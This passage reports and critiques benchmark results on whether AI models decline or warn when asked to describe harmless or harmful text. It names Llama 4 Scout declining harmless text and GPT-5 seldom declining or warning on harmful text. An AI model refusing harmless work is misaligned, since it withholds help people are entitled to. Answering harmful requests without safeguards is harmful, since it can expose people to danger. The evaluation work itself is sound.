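Apart from Llama 4 Scout, the models hardly ever declined to describe harmless text. When the text was harmful, GPT-4.1 usually declined. GPT-5 almost never declined, but it seldom added the warning that the benchmark tests for. GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate of safe completions, at only 12.9%.

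The "declined" column seems to include safe completions, because people who took the same test scored 100% on both measures. If so, most of GPT-5 Nano's refusals were the kind of response that Ren and colleagues wanted, and almost none of GPT-4.1's were. Ren and colleagues describe the models' direct answers as dangerous, which may be too harsh, since a model can read out a question about making a bomb without answering it.
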